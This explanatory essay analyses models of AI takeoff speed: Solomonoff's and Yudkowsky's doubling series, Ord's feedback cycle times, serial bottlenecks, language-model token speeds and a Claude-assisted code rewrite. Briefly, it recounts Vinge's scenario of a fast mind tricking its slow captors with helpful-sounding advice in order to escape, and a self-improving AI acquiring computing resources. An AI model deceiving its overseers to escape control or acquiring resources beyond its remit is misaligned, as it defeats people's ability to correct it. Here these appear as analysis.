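In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) asked what would happen once machines could match human researchers in fields such as computer science. He used c for the size of the research community, human and machine, with c = 1 for the human computer scientists alone. x is the computing power that a dollar buys, and it also starts at 1. R is the yearly spending on machine researchers, scaled so that a year's spending at R = 1 and starting prices buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has.

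The community grows by whatever the money buys:

dc/dt = Rx

Computing power per dollar grows by a percentage each year, and that percentage is proportional to the size of the community:

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Solomonoff assumed that the human community alone would double x every four years, which makes A equal to (ln 2)/4, or 0.173. A community twice as large would double x in two years.

To combine the equations, rewrite the growth of x as dx/dt = Acx and multiply both sides by R. Because Rx equals dc/dt, the result is R dx/dt = Ac dc/dt. Integrating both sides gives Rx = Ac²/2 plus a constant, and the starting values fix the constant at R − A/2. Replacing Rx with dc/dt leaves a single equation:

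dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Once c is large, the community's growth rate is proportional to the square of its size. A community twice as large grows four times as fast, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before, whereas in exponential growth every doubling takes the same time. The doubling times therefore add up to a finite total, and c exceeds every finite size before that time has elapsed.

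Solomonoff's printed times to infinity are all slightly too long:

| Yearly spending (R) | Solomonoff's figure | Exact solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 years | 4.52 years |
| 0.1 | 11.11 years | 11.00 years |
| 0.01 | 21.51 years | 21.38 years |

The errors don't affect his argument. Cutting the budget to a hundredth makes the wait less than five times as long, because each dollar buys more research as time passes.

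The middle row was Solomonoff's main example. He guessed that hardware with the computing power of a brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the world's computer scientists, would have cost $100 billion. If prices halved every four years, they would cost $100 million by 2025, and spending $10 million a year from then on would lead to the infinity in 2036. Someone would also have to work out how to program the machines. He thought a general theory of problem solving might take one to fifty years.

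He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down. He expected only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold within the eleven years. In the exact solution, the community takes 5.3 years to double and 9.8 years to grow tenfold. It reaches a hundred times its original size about six weeks before the infinity, and a thousand times four days before.

### More researchers or faster ones?

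Solomonoff's equations describe a growing number of researchers who each think at the same speed, although Chalmers and Ord both credit him with the argument from ever-faster machines. Chalmers calls this growth a "population explosion" in a footnote. It raises throughput, the total work that all the researchers do in a year, but not serial speed, which is how quickly one researcher gets through steps that must be done in order.

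Solomonoff also assumed in his equations that doubling the size of the community doubles its rate of progress. In an afterthought, he suggested that one large machine might do better, because its parts could have full access to one another, while human scientists can share ideas only through the narrow channel of language. He added that he might have underestimated the cost of brain-equivalent hardware by a factor of 3 to 10.

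Yudkowsky made speed the centre of the argument in a 1996 web essay, which Chalmers quotes. Suppose that two years of research double the speed of computers. Machines of human ability take over the research, and after two years their own speed doubles. They now do two years' work in one calendar year, so the next doubling takes a year, the one after that takes six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

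The speed argument works only if the researchers themselves run on the new chips. *Sustained Strong Recursion* discusses how much the chip maker Intel would slow down if its engineers had only ten-year-old computers, or speed up if they had computers from ten years in the future. Better computers would help, but the engineers' brains would still run at the same speed, so there is no reason to expect progress to change in proportion to computer speed.

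Four years is too long to count as a fast takeoff, but the last six months could count as one, since they begin with machines eight times as fast as at the start and contain all the remaining doublings. A higher starting speed would also shorten the whole series. If the first machines of human ability thought a hundred times as fast as people, two years of work would take them about a week, and the series would be over in about two weeks.

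### Adding intelligence to speed

Chalmers combines this with Good's intelligence explosion. Suppose that every two subjective years, meaning two years of work as the machines experience it, they produce successors that are twice as fast and also 10% more intelligent. The calendar is the same as before:

| Steps completed | Speed | Intelligence | Time left in the series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.10 | 2 years |
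| 5 | 32 | 1.61 | 46 days |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2.59 | 34 hours |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 6.73 | 2 minutes |

If the machines didn't get faster, ten steps would take twenty years. The gains in intelligence don't shorten the series, because Chalmers's example gives every step the same amount of subjective time. More intelligent designers might need less time for each step, so the example may understate the combined effect of greater speed and intelligence. It also assumes that each step adds another 10% to intelligence. If the gains halved each time, as in Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, the machines would finish the series quickly but become only modestly more intelligent.

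Ord's general condition for ability to reach infinity at a finite date is that cycle times shrink rapidly towards zero, and how much each cycle adds hardly matters. Suppose the cycles take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. These times add up to infinity, so ability doesn't become infinite at any finite date, even if each cycle multiplies it by an astronomical amount. If the nth cycle takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total time is finite. Ability then becomes infinite at a definite date, even if the cycles add only 1, then 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

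### How fragile is the infinity?

Hans Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, replaced the separate steps with a smooth curve. He assumed that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed of computers by the same factor. If a fixed number of people add knowledge steadily, speed grows exponentially, as it had for decades under Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power. If computers instead add knowledge in proportion to their speed, their speed becomes infinite at a finite date.

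When people and computers both contribute to making computers faster, speed stays close to an exponential trend for a long time. Suppose human research alone doubled speed every two years. Fourteen years before the point where the model gives infinite speed, computers would be less than 1% faster than the trend. One year before that point, they would be 3.4 times as fast as the trend. A long record of steady growth is therefore poor evidence against a later explosion, though it isn't evidence for one either.

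Moravec thought his assumption about knowledge "surely too optimistic", because new discoveries often make old ones obsolete instead of adding to them. When he made speed only proportional to knowledge, knowledge grew exponentially and no longer reached infinity in a finite time. It did again when he also made the number of computers proportional to knowledge, because total computing power then grew with the square of knowledge.

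In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) found that growth proportional to any power of the current level above 1 reaches infinity in a finite time. If computing power starts out growing at a rate that would double it in two years, it reaches infinity after about 2.9 years with a power of 2, 29 years with a power of 1.1, and 289 years with a power of 1.01. Many changes to the assumptions therefore still produce an infinity, but they may delay it too long for a fast takeoff.

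The human population grew this way for a long time. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, describes a model by the economist Michael Kremer in which more people have more ideas, and better technology feeds more people. Population then grows in proportion to its own square, as Solomonoff's research community does. Ord reports that over the past million years the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. But growth fell below this curve in the 1970s, when the population was still only a few billion. Sandberg treats the infinity that such a model predicts as a sign that some other process must take over before the predicted date, and argues that the model can still describe growth well up to that point.

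*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) cites Robin Hanson's estimates that the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years before farming, then every 900 years until the Industrial Revolution, and every 15 years since. Hanson suggests that superhuman machines might make it double every month or week. These figures show that large accelerations have happened before, but three periods are too few to predict the size of the next one.

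### What the series takes for granted

The four-year series assumes that research consists entirely of thought. If part of each doubling happens outside the machine, such as building a chip factory, faster thinking doesn't shorten that part.

The speed argument also assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of subjective work. If each doubling instead takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the intervals are 2 years, 1.5 years, 1.125 years and so on, which add up to eight years instead of four. If each takes twice as much work as the last, every interval is two years and there is no acceleration. Ord points out that sustaining Moore's law has taken more and more labour and capital.

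Finally, the series assumes that no physical limit stops it. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics almost certainly rule out infinite speed, but he thinks human thought is unlikely to be anywhere near what they allow. A high speed limit would hardly change the timing. If computers could get at most a thousand times as fast, the series would stop about 34 hours before its four years were up. A minimum cycle length would matter more. If cycles couldn't get shorter than a month, for example, and each one multiplied ability by the same factor, growth would eventually become exponential, though possibly very steep.

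Yudkowsky soon stopped defending the series as a forecast. In *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument* (1998), a message to a mailing list, he called it an illustration of positive feedback and said it didn't describe a plausible situation. He saw no justification for continuing the doublings forever, or for assuming that AI researchers would have exactly the same abilities as human ones. But he still expected an explosion within a year of the first machine with superhuman scientific ability, and he thought the scenario was too pessimistic because it left out gains in intelligence and new technologies such as nanotechnology. According to Chalmers, Yudkowsky later marked the essay "obsolete" and no longer endorses its argument from hardware trends or its date for the singularity, 2021. By 2013, Yudkowsky wanted people on each side to state how much improvement they expect from a given investment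 in AI, so that evidence could count against them.

A takeoff could still be fast and dangerous without the infinity. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

### A dog's mind at high speed

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge doubted that speed alone would produce the most important changes. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) imagines running a dog's mind at very high speed and asks whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. He calls a mind that is only faster than ours "weakly superhuman". A "strongly superhuman" mind would differ from ours in more than speed, perhaps as much as ours differs from a dog's. Hutter likewise points out that people are more intelligent than dogs but don't think faster.

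Vinge's example is convincing about dogs, but the speed argument starts from machines that can already do research. A dog could never design a chip, however long it had, but human engineers have done so repeatedly without any change in their brains. Vinge also allows that a dog's mind might achieve something different if someone cleverly rewired it first. Fast researchers of human ability would have a lot of time to look for ways to rewire themselves.

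Even weak superhumanity could be dangerous. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly than you. Over years of your time, you could probably think of advice that sounded helpful to them and would also set you free.

A related objection is that computers have long outpaced people at arithmetic without becoming intelligent, so speed can't be what they lack. This doesn't refute the speed argument, which is about what happens after people have solved the software problem. Chalmers agrees that software has been the greater obstacle. The objection is, however, a good reason to distrust any forecast that dates human-level AI by extrapolating chip speeds.

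Speed does sometimes add to intelligence. A chess program that searches more positions in the same time usually finds better moves. But Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) points out that the ratings of chess programs rose in a nearly straight line for over thirty years while computing power grew exponentially. On the Elo scale used for these ratings, a player rated 100 points above another should win 64% of the time. CITP concludes that exponential gains in speed brought only linear gains in skill.

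Ord replies that the Elo scale is logarithmic. Each 400-point gain multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. The chess record shows that extra computing power improves play, but because neither scale is clearly the right measure of intelligence, it can't show whether the returns are diminishing in the sense that matters for an intelligence explosion.

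Hutter explains why the benefit of speed varies. If a machine speeds up while its surroundings don't, it can think longer about each observation, which should improve its decisions. But it receives less new information for each hour of its own thought, and eventually it may have little left to work out from what it knows. Many AI programs improve with more time, and some reach the best possible answer to simple, well-defined problems. On complicated learning problems, they tend to stop improving before they reach the best answer.

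### Who would notice?

Hutter also asks who would experience an explosion. He imagines a society of minds living in a simulated world. If new hardware speeds up the minds and their surroundings equally, they notice no change within that world, because their clocks speed up too and their conversations take as long as before by those clocks. If they can see the physical world, it seems to slow down. If hardware speed rose to infinity at a finite date, they could live through an endless future in a finite amount of our time.

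Adding more minds instead of speeding them up would not make any individual more intelligent, though the larger society might produce more inventions per year. People outside might not recognize an intelligence explosion either. They could record events and play them back in slow motion for a while, but they would keep falling further behind. Hutter suggests that the activity might eventually look like random noise, because perfectly compressed information does. He asks whether an intelligence explosion has actually happened if nobody inside or outside perceives it.

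Rapid change in the outside world, measured in outside time, is enough for a takeoff. In one of Hutter's scenarios, the simulated society keeps turning more matter into computers. People outside would notice this even if they didn't understand what the society's members were thinking, because they would be competing with the society for resources.

His unchanged society also has to live entirely inside the computer, but the researchers in the speed argument need new chips, which come from factories in the physical world. If those researchers thought a thousand times as fast as people, a three-month wait for a delivery would feel like 250 years to them.

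## How much faster than people do machines work?

Current language models are far from thinking a thousand times as fast as people. The leading ones produce words at about ten times a common estimate of the human rate. Groups of AI agents can speed up a large project more than tenfold, but this is partly because many copies work at once without resting.

### Clock speeds and thought

A tick of a processor's clock isn't a thought, or even a useful step in one, as Ege Erdil argues in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. Yet the largest claims about machine speed usually come from comparing hardware. The clock in an AI processor ticks about a billion times a second, while a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, typically fires 1 to 100 times a second. The clock is therefore at least ten million times as fast.

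A language model works mostly by multiplying lists of numbers by large tables of weights. Nvidia's A100 chip takes about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks, for even the smallest of these multiplications, largely because data takes time to reach the circuits that do the arithmetic. A multiplication large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds. A typical model has around 100 layers with at least two multiplications each. Each multiplication depends on the result of the one before, so 200 of them take about 20 milliseconds. This run through all the layers, called a forward pass, produces one token, and the next pass can't start until the model has that token. The model therefore writes about 50 tokens a second, or one every 28 million ticks.

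The chip can process many requests during the same 20 milliseconds, which raises its throughput but doesn't speed up any single chain of thought. Erdil suggests comparing total arithmetic instead. He estimates that the brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, roughly the same as Nvidia's H100 chip, and that a forward pass takes 10^11 to 10^12 operations. A computer with the brain's capacity could then produce 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second, so he sees no meaningful sense in which present models think faster than people.

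His argument refutes the clock comparison, but this last conclusion doesn't follow. Operations per second measure throughput, which he has just shown can differ greatly from serial speed. In the discussion below his post, he accepts that a model writing 50 tokens a second produces perhaps 20 words in the time a person takes to type one. He contrasts that with multiplying whole numbers, at which computers are at least ten billion times as fast as people. The advantage depends heavily on the task, and machines can even be slower than people. In 1997, chess programs on ordinary computers could match the best human players only if the programs had far more time.

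Different hardware might widen the gap. One commenter proposed giving every weight in a network its own multiplying circuit, and thought this could make the network about a million times as fast as a brain. A model with 175 billion weights would need about 310,000 times as many of these circuits as an H100 has. Erdil answered that a single chip with 10^15 of them would cover about two square kilometres, and that the speed of light would then limit its clock to around 300,000 cycles a second. The commenter preferred thousands of smaller chips with optical links, but he also expected slower, shared hardware to earn more from the same silicon. The writer Gwern, in *LLMs can be faster*, argues more modestly that no law of nature limits thought to human speed.

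### Counting words

Words per minute are a better measure, because both people and language models produce words. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt used them in his 2023 forecast, *What will GPT 2030 look like*. He took the human rate to be 380 words a minute, or about 500 tokens. People read about 300 words a minute and can follow speech at around 400, and one study put silent thought at 380. The study also found that people think in clipped phrases, which came to about 4,200 words a minute when written out as full sentences. By that count, people would think eleven times as fast as the rate Steinhardt used.

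Steinhardt's team measured GPT-4 in April 2023. The other speeds in this table come from Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* in autumn 2026, which also scores models on a broad index of ability:

| Model and reasoning setting | Ability index | Tokens per second | Multiple of human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | not listed | 8 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 57 | 79 | 9 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 59 | 83 | 10 |
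| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 58 | 97 | 12 |
| K2 Horizon 375B | 18 | 681 | 82 |
| Celeris-1 | not listed | 1,663 | 200 |

Steinhardt's median forecast for 2030 was 5 times human speed, and he gave even odds that the figure would fall between 0.5 and 20. The leading models have passed his median about four years early. He had expected speed to settle near 5 because users would gain little from anything faster, which was reasonable when people read most of what a model wrote. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* explains that models now reason at length before they answer and work inside long automated loops, so it is useful for them to generate text faster than people can read.

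The time a model takes to finish a task depends on how many tokens it uses as well as how fast it writes them. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had the same score on the index at their highest settings. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra used about 27,000 tokens per task and Fable 78,000. At the leaderboard's speeds of 79 and 65 tokens a second, Astra would need about six minutes of writing per task and Fable 20. Astra would therefore finish 3.5 times as fast as Fable, though it writes only 1.2 times as fast.

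On its highest setting, Claude Opus 5.5 took nearly 11 minutes to begin its answer, then about five seconds to write some 500 tokens. A person could type that much text in around six minutes, though composing it might take longer. On its lowest setting, the model began within five seconds, but its index score fell from 58 to 35.

### Trading copies for speed

Steinhardt also forecast that a developer could run the 2030 model at 125 times human speed by giving up four fifths of its throughput. The reasoning comes from his earlier analysis, *How fast can we perform a forward pass*.

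To speed up a multiplication, a developer can cut the table of weights into square tiles and give each tile to a different chip. Each chip reads its tile from memory and applies it to a batch of requests. In the most efficient arrangement, the reading and the arithmetic take equally long. If the developer then cuts each tile's height and width, and the batch size, to a fifth, each tile has 1/25 as many weights, and the chip reads it in 1/25 of the time. The arithmetic takes 1/125 of the time, because there are also a fifth as many requests, so the chip spends four fifths of its time waiting for memory. The model runs 25 times as fast, but each chip does a fifth as much useful work per second.

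In general, dividing all three sizes by k makes the model k² times as fast and divides throughput by k. With k = 5, a model that starts at 5 times human speed reaches 125 times human speed. One fast copy then does the work of 125 people, but it replaces 125 slower copies that together did the work of 625.

Steinhardt misapplied this rule. He estimated that 1.8 million copies at 5 times human speed could each do a year's work in 2.4 months, then wrote that the same hardware could run 360,000 copies at 125 times human speed, each doing a year's work in three days. Under the rule, there would be only 14,400 copies at that speed. To do 360,000 years of work, they would need 25 rounds of three days each, which is again 2.4 months.

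### Where the square rule fails

The rule leaves out the time that chips spend communicating. After each multiplication, they have to combine their partial results, and even the shortest message takes a minimum time. Steinhardt knew that this delay would eventually end the gains, and Erdil (2025) estimated how soon that would happen in *Inference Economics of Language Models*.

This table applies the simplest version of his formula to Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, running on H100 chips:

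| Chips per copy | Reading weights (milliseconds per token) | Communicating (milliseconds per token) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.6 | 0.6 | 90 |
| 16 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 220 |
| 26 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 234 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 5.8 | 160 |

Cutting each tile's height and width to a fifth takes 25 times as many chips per copy, from 4 to 100, for example. The square rule predicts that this would make the model 25 times as fast, but by Erdil's formula it would be less than twice as fast, and adding chips beyond 26 would slow it down. The formula is crude, but in 2024 the fastest company serving this model on Nvidia chips reached about 150 tokens a second, so even a perfect arrangement would have been only about 1.6 times as fast.

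Speed rises only with the cube root of the rate at which chips can read memory, so doubling the speed would take memory eight times as fast. Larger models are slower. In Erdil's approximation, a model with four times as many weights runs at half the speed. Speculative decoding can double speed. A method that needs little compute guesses several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them all in one pass.

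Speeds in 2026 are consistent with this. Celeris-1 shows that a language model can reach 125 times the human benchmark, but none of the leading models comes close. But these figures cover only what companies choose to sell. A developer could run a few copies faster for its own research, at a higher cost per token, and the leaderboard would not show it.

### Time to finish a task

For research, the most useful measure is the calendar time a machine takes to finish a job that takes a skilled person a known time. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, reports a model's "time horizon", which measures the length, in human working time, of the tasks the model can complete, though many readers mistake it for a measure of calendar time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 model a horizon of about 110 minutes, which means that o3 should succeed on about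 half of the tasks that take a skilled person 110 minutes. An agent that finished such tasks in five minutes would have the same horizon as one that took five hours, if they succeeded equally often.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that when AI systems solve a task, they are usually much faster than people. But the human times are probably longer than an experienced employee would need, because, according to METR, the people who did the tasks knew much less about the background than professionals doing similar work in their own jobs.

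Failures and checking reduce the advantage further. Suppose a task takes a person two hours, and an agent attempts it in ten minutes, twelve times as fast, with a 50% chance of success. If a person needs 20 minutes to check the result and does the task by hand when the agent has failed, the average time is 90 minutes (10 + 20 + half of 120), so the work goes about 1.3 times as fast as it would without the agent. If the agent instead keeps trying until it succeeds, with a check after each attempt, the average is an hour, or twice as fast. Even if the agent worked instantly, these figures would rise only to 1.5 and three, because checking and redoing work would take the person just as long.

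Steinhardt foresaw a similar problem. He guessed that the 2030 model could work for several human-equivalent days before it needed outside correction. If that means three eight-hour days, a model would need correction about every five hours at 5 times human speed and about every 12 minutes at 125 times human speed.

### Speed, numbers and stamina

An AI system can finish before a person does because it thinks faster, because there are more copies of it, or because it doesn't rest. Suppose a job takes 40 hours of thought, and each step depends on the last. A person who starts at nine on Monday morning and works an ordinary week finishes on Friday evening. A machine that starts at the same time and thinks at human speed, but never stops, finishes at one o'clock on Wednesday morning. A hundred copies of that machine finish no sooner, because the steps can't be divided among them. A machine that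 thinks ten times as fast finishes at one o'clock on Monday afternoon.

If the job had a hundred independent parts instead, the hundred copies would finish first. Working without rest gives a one-time gain of about four times a person's 40 hours a week. The speed argument depends mainly on faster thought, because the steps it describes have to happen in order.

The three are hard to tell apart on a real project. Jarred Sumner, who co-founded Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, works at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. He used Claude to translate Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust. He published his account in July 2026, about two months after first promising it, so the work dates from the spring. *The Rustification of Bun* reports that the job took 11 days and about 50 automated workflows, and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.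 Sumner estimated that a small team of engineers would have needed a year, or 33 times as long.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* gives the times for two steps of the rewrite. Sumner found the translation too slow at first, so he split it into four parts with 16 copies of Claude on each. In about two days, the 64 copies translated 535,496 lines, and each set of changes went through two further reviews for faults. None of the new code would compile, meaning the computer could not yet turn it into a working program. Claude fixed about 1,600 errors in about 12 more hours.

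During the translation, the group averaged about 186 lines a minute, or three per copy. A person can type three lines in a minute, but nobody could translate unfamiliar code at that rate for two days without sleep. Much of the group's speed therefore came from the number of copies and their ability to keep working without rest.

The project's totals don't show how much each advantage contributed. If Sumner's small team had four people, each working 2,000 hours a year, the job would have taken them 8,000 hours. Eleven days contain 264 hours, so Claude did about 30 hours of human work in each hour. That could have been one copy thinking 30 times as fast as a person, 30 copies at human speed, or 64 at about half human speed. Working without rest also helped, since a person working 40 hours a week would need more than six weeks to work 264 hours. Giving the same job to a single copy would show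 how much of the speed came from using many copies.

The comparison with people is also only an estimate, since no human team did the work. Anthropic likewise says such translations took years until recently, but it sells the model that did this one. The job suited AI agents unusually well because the old program specified exactly what the new one should do, and much of the translation could proceed in parallel. Bun also had a test suite with a million checks that worked for either language.

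Those tests replaced much of the human checking, but not all. Willison (2026) quotes Sumner as saying that he spent most of the 11 days, and time afterwards, monitoring the workflows, reading their output for bugs and telling Claude how to correct the process. He could not have reviewed every line, because the port added more than a million, and reading them all in 11 eight-hour days would have meant reading more than three a second. By July, Willison had found signs that the new version was running inside Anthropic's own coding tool on millions of devices. That is good evidence that the translation works, but the 11 days do not include the later supervision and repairs.

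## What limits the gain from faster thinking?

Faster thinking shortens only the thinking part of a project. AI researchers also wait for training runs, experiments and new chips, which take just as long however fast the researchers think. These delays limit the gain from speed alone and prevent the series of ever-shorter doublings from reaching infinity. They don't rule out a fast takeoff, which depends on how long the delays are and how well fast thinkers could get around them. There is little evidence about either.

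### Amdahl's law

The computer designer Gene Amdahl gave his name to a rule for such cases. Suppose thought takes up a fraction p of a project's time and becomes s times as fast. The whole project then speeds up by this factor:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If thought takes up 80% of a project's time and becomes 100 times as fast, the project takes 0.2 + 0.008 = 0.208 of its original time, so it runs about 4.8 times as fast. Even instant thought would make it only five times as fast, because the other 20% takes as long as before.

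| Share of time spent on thought | Thought 10 times as fast | Thought 100 times as fast | Instant thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

Once thinking is fast, speeding it up further adds little to the overall gain. If thinking originally takes 80% of the time, going from 100 to 1,000 times human speed raises the overall gain only from 4.8 to 4.98. Keeping thought at 100 times human speed and halving the delays would raise it to 9.3.

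Fields differ in how much thinking limits their progress. Yudkowsky contrasts mathematics, where researchers' thinking is almost the only limit, with astronomy, where doubling everyone's speed of thought would leave them "twice as frustrated about telescope time". He notes that most laboratories close at night, which suggests that they are short of researchers' time rather than equipment. By that test, AI research looks more like astronomy, because companies try to keep their expensive chips busy day and night, although much of that work is serving customers.

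Amdahl's law assumes that no amount of thinking can replace any of the waiting. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones instead lets the strength of the bottlenecks vary. In his model, AI's effect on a field depends on how strong the bottlenecks are, what share of research tasks AI performs, and how productive it is at those tasks.

### A fixed delay in every step

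In the original halving series, each doubling of computer speed takes two years of work by the machines' own clocks, so all the doublings fit into four calendar years. Suppose each doubling also needs half a calendar year to make the new chips or train the new model. The steps then take 2.5, 1.5, 1, 0.75 and 0.625 years, approaching half a year but never falling below it.

| Doublings completed | Speed | Original series | With a half-year delay | With a one-week delay |
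|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 years | 2.5 years | 2.0 years |
| 5 | 32 | 3.9 years | 6.4 years | 4.0 years |
| 10 | 1,024 | 4.0 years | 9.0 years | 4.2 years |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 4.0 years | 14.0 years | 4.4 years |

If every step includes a fixed delay, only finitely many steps fit before a given date, so speed never becomes infinite. With the half-year delay, growth approaches an exponential that quadruples speed every year. Thought takes up 80% of the first step, so later steps shrink toward a fifth of its length, the limit given by Amdahl's law.

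The length of the delay matters far more than its existence. With a one-week delay, speed still rises from about a thousand to about a million times the original in ten weeks. That would be a fast takeoff by any definition, though the speed never becomes infinite.

### Cycle time

In August 2026, Ord worked out the general theory of feedback delays. Most models of an intelligence explosion use equations in which ability grows continuously, but Ord objects that feedback comes in rounds. When a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker, each round of audio feedback takes about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to cross the gap. These rounds are too short to hear separately, so a continuous equation describes them well enough. In AI development, however, one round may take months or years.

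A minimum length for each round of improvement changes which kinds of growth are possible. Suppose each round takes six months and squares a system's ability on some scale, starting from 2. Over two years, ability rises from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536. This is much faster than exponential growth, but every value is finite. In a continuous model, ability that grew in proportion to its own square would become infinite at a definite date. Ord concludes that when rounds have a minimum length, growth is normally faster than exponential but never becomes infinite, a pattern that is rare in continuous models.

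He warns against using doubling time to judge whether an infinity is approaching. Doubling time depends on both how long a round lasts and how much it adds. In the squaring example, it falls from six months in the first round to about three weeks in the fourth, although all the rounds are equally long. Similarly, if some measure of AI ability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after, and so on, it would rise about 310-fold in a year without heading for an infinity.

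Ord's examples of feedback loops vary widely in length. An agent can rewrite its own harness in seconds, while better pretraining takes months to develop. Inventing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method that prints the finest patterns on chips, would take decades. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of gains soon if nothing else changes. The coding agents that rewrote their own harnesses were limited in the same way, because the language model they depended on was frozen.

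If every cycle has a minimum length, Ord thinks an explosion would probably go through several phases. Ability first grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As machines take over the research, the cycles get shorter and the growth rate climbs. When the cycles can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a faster rate, then slows as ability nears a ceiling. For example, if each cycle doubles ability and the cycles shrink from a year to a month, growth rises from twofold to 4,096-fold a year.

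Ord suggests that progress might stop before it reaches the limit of intelligence, because silicon chips or neural networks can't be improved further, or because there is too little data to train some skills.

He also points out that some measures could become infinite without much happening. For example, a model that did METR-style tasks with perfect reliability would have an infinite METR time horizon, but might still be poor at learning or original thought.

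No measurement over a limited period can prove that an infinity is coming or rule one out, because the cycles might later stop shrinking or start shrinking faster. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their cycle times, particularly for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. If cycles have a minimum length, his mathematics rules out the infinity. How fast a takeoff could be depends on that minimum length, which can't be determined by mathematics alone.

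### Where AI research has to wait

Part of the delay comes from gradient training, in which adjustments to a network must happen in order because each starts from the weights left by the last. A run of 200,000 adjustments at ten seconds each takes 23 days. Extra chips can shorten each adjustment, but only until the chips spend most of their time exchanging results. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report for Epoch AI, likewise argues that more computing power lets researchers run more experiments at once, but that shortening each experiment takes technical advances, such as faster chips.

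A trained model must also do some of its work in sequence. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues that progress in reasoning, decision-making and predicting how a system changes over time needs longer chains of sequential computation, not just more parallel computation.

Computing power is also scarce. A company needs the same chips to train models, serve customers and test ideas, and automated researchers would need them too. Suppose a company has enough chips to run 100 experiments a week, and its staff think of 200 worth trying. Researchers who think a hundred times as fast might think of 20,000, but the company could still run only 100. The faster researchers would help only if they chose a better 100 or made the experiments smaller.

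Tadepalli's model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes only the computing power that runs automated researchers. He acknowledges that he therefore can't use it to determine when a shortage of computing power for training or experiments would prevent an explosion.

Buying more chips takes time as well. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes that each tenfold increase in a company's stock of computing power adds a year to the time between planning and use. A cluster of the size expected around 2030 from the simple trend would then arrive around 2035. Epoch AI warns that researchers may find it harder to get enough computing power for experiments.

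The longest delays are in manufacturing. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes improvements in software, chip technology and chip production. Software has the shortest delays because a new version requires only a training run, while expanding chip production requires new factories.

Yudkowsky therefore expects a self-improving AI to avoid building factories for as long as it can. An improvement of 0.1% every hour, if the gains compound, multiplies ability about 6,300 times in a year, which far exceeds a hundredfold return after one year. An AI would do better to rewrite its own code or rent more of the computers that already exist. This holds only while the small gains continue, and Yudkowsky accepts that code improvements eventually reach a ceiling. The time needed to build factories would then limit how fast the AI improves.

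### Selection and its slowest test

An evolutionary search also has to wait for its slowest test. Suppose 99 of the engineer's walking robots finish their test in one minute and the last takes ten. The engineer can't pick the best twenty until the slow robot has finished, so the round takes ten minutes, and most of the computers sit idle for nine of them.

The engineer could stop every test after a minute, or start testing a new robot whenever a computer becomes free. Either method saves time but changes what the search selects for. A network that learns slowly but ends up with the best gait would fail a one-minute test. Without fixed rounds, candidates with short tests would have offspring sooner.

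In autoresearch, a system by the programmer Andrej Karpathy, an AI agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for a fixed five minutes, and keeps the change if the result improves. SkyPilot, which makes software for running AI jobs on rented computers, reports that the basic version runs about 12 experiments an hour. Twelve five-minute runs fill an hour, so the agent's thinking can take hardly any time, and a faster agent would gain almost nothing. More processors would allow more experiments at once, but an experiment that builds on an earlier result still couldn't start until that five-minute run finished.

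The delay becomes serious when each candidate takes a long time to produce. The Darwin Gödel Machine's 80 rounds took about two weeks. If each round had required a month of training a new language model, they would have taken nearly seven years. Selection among people would be far slower. *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of part of Bostrom's book, notes that the time children take to grow up limits the pace of genetic enhancement. At 25 years per generation, ten rounds of the breeding programme Good proposed would take 250 years.

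### How many researchers can work at once?

Automation would greatly increase the number of researchers as well as their speed. According to Trammell, the standard models assume that each doubling of research effort speeds up progress by the same proportion, however large the effort already is. He finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes. They would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

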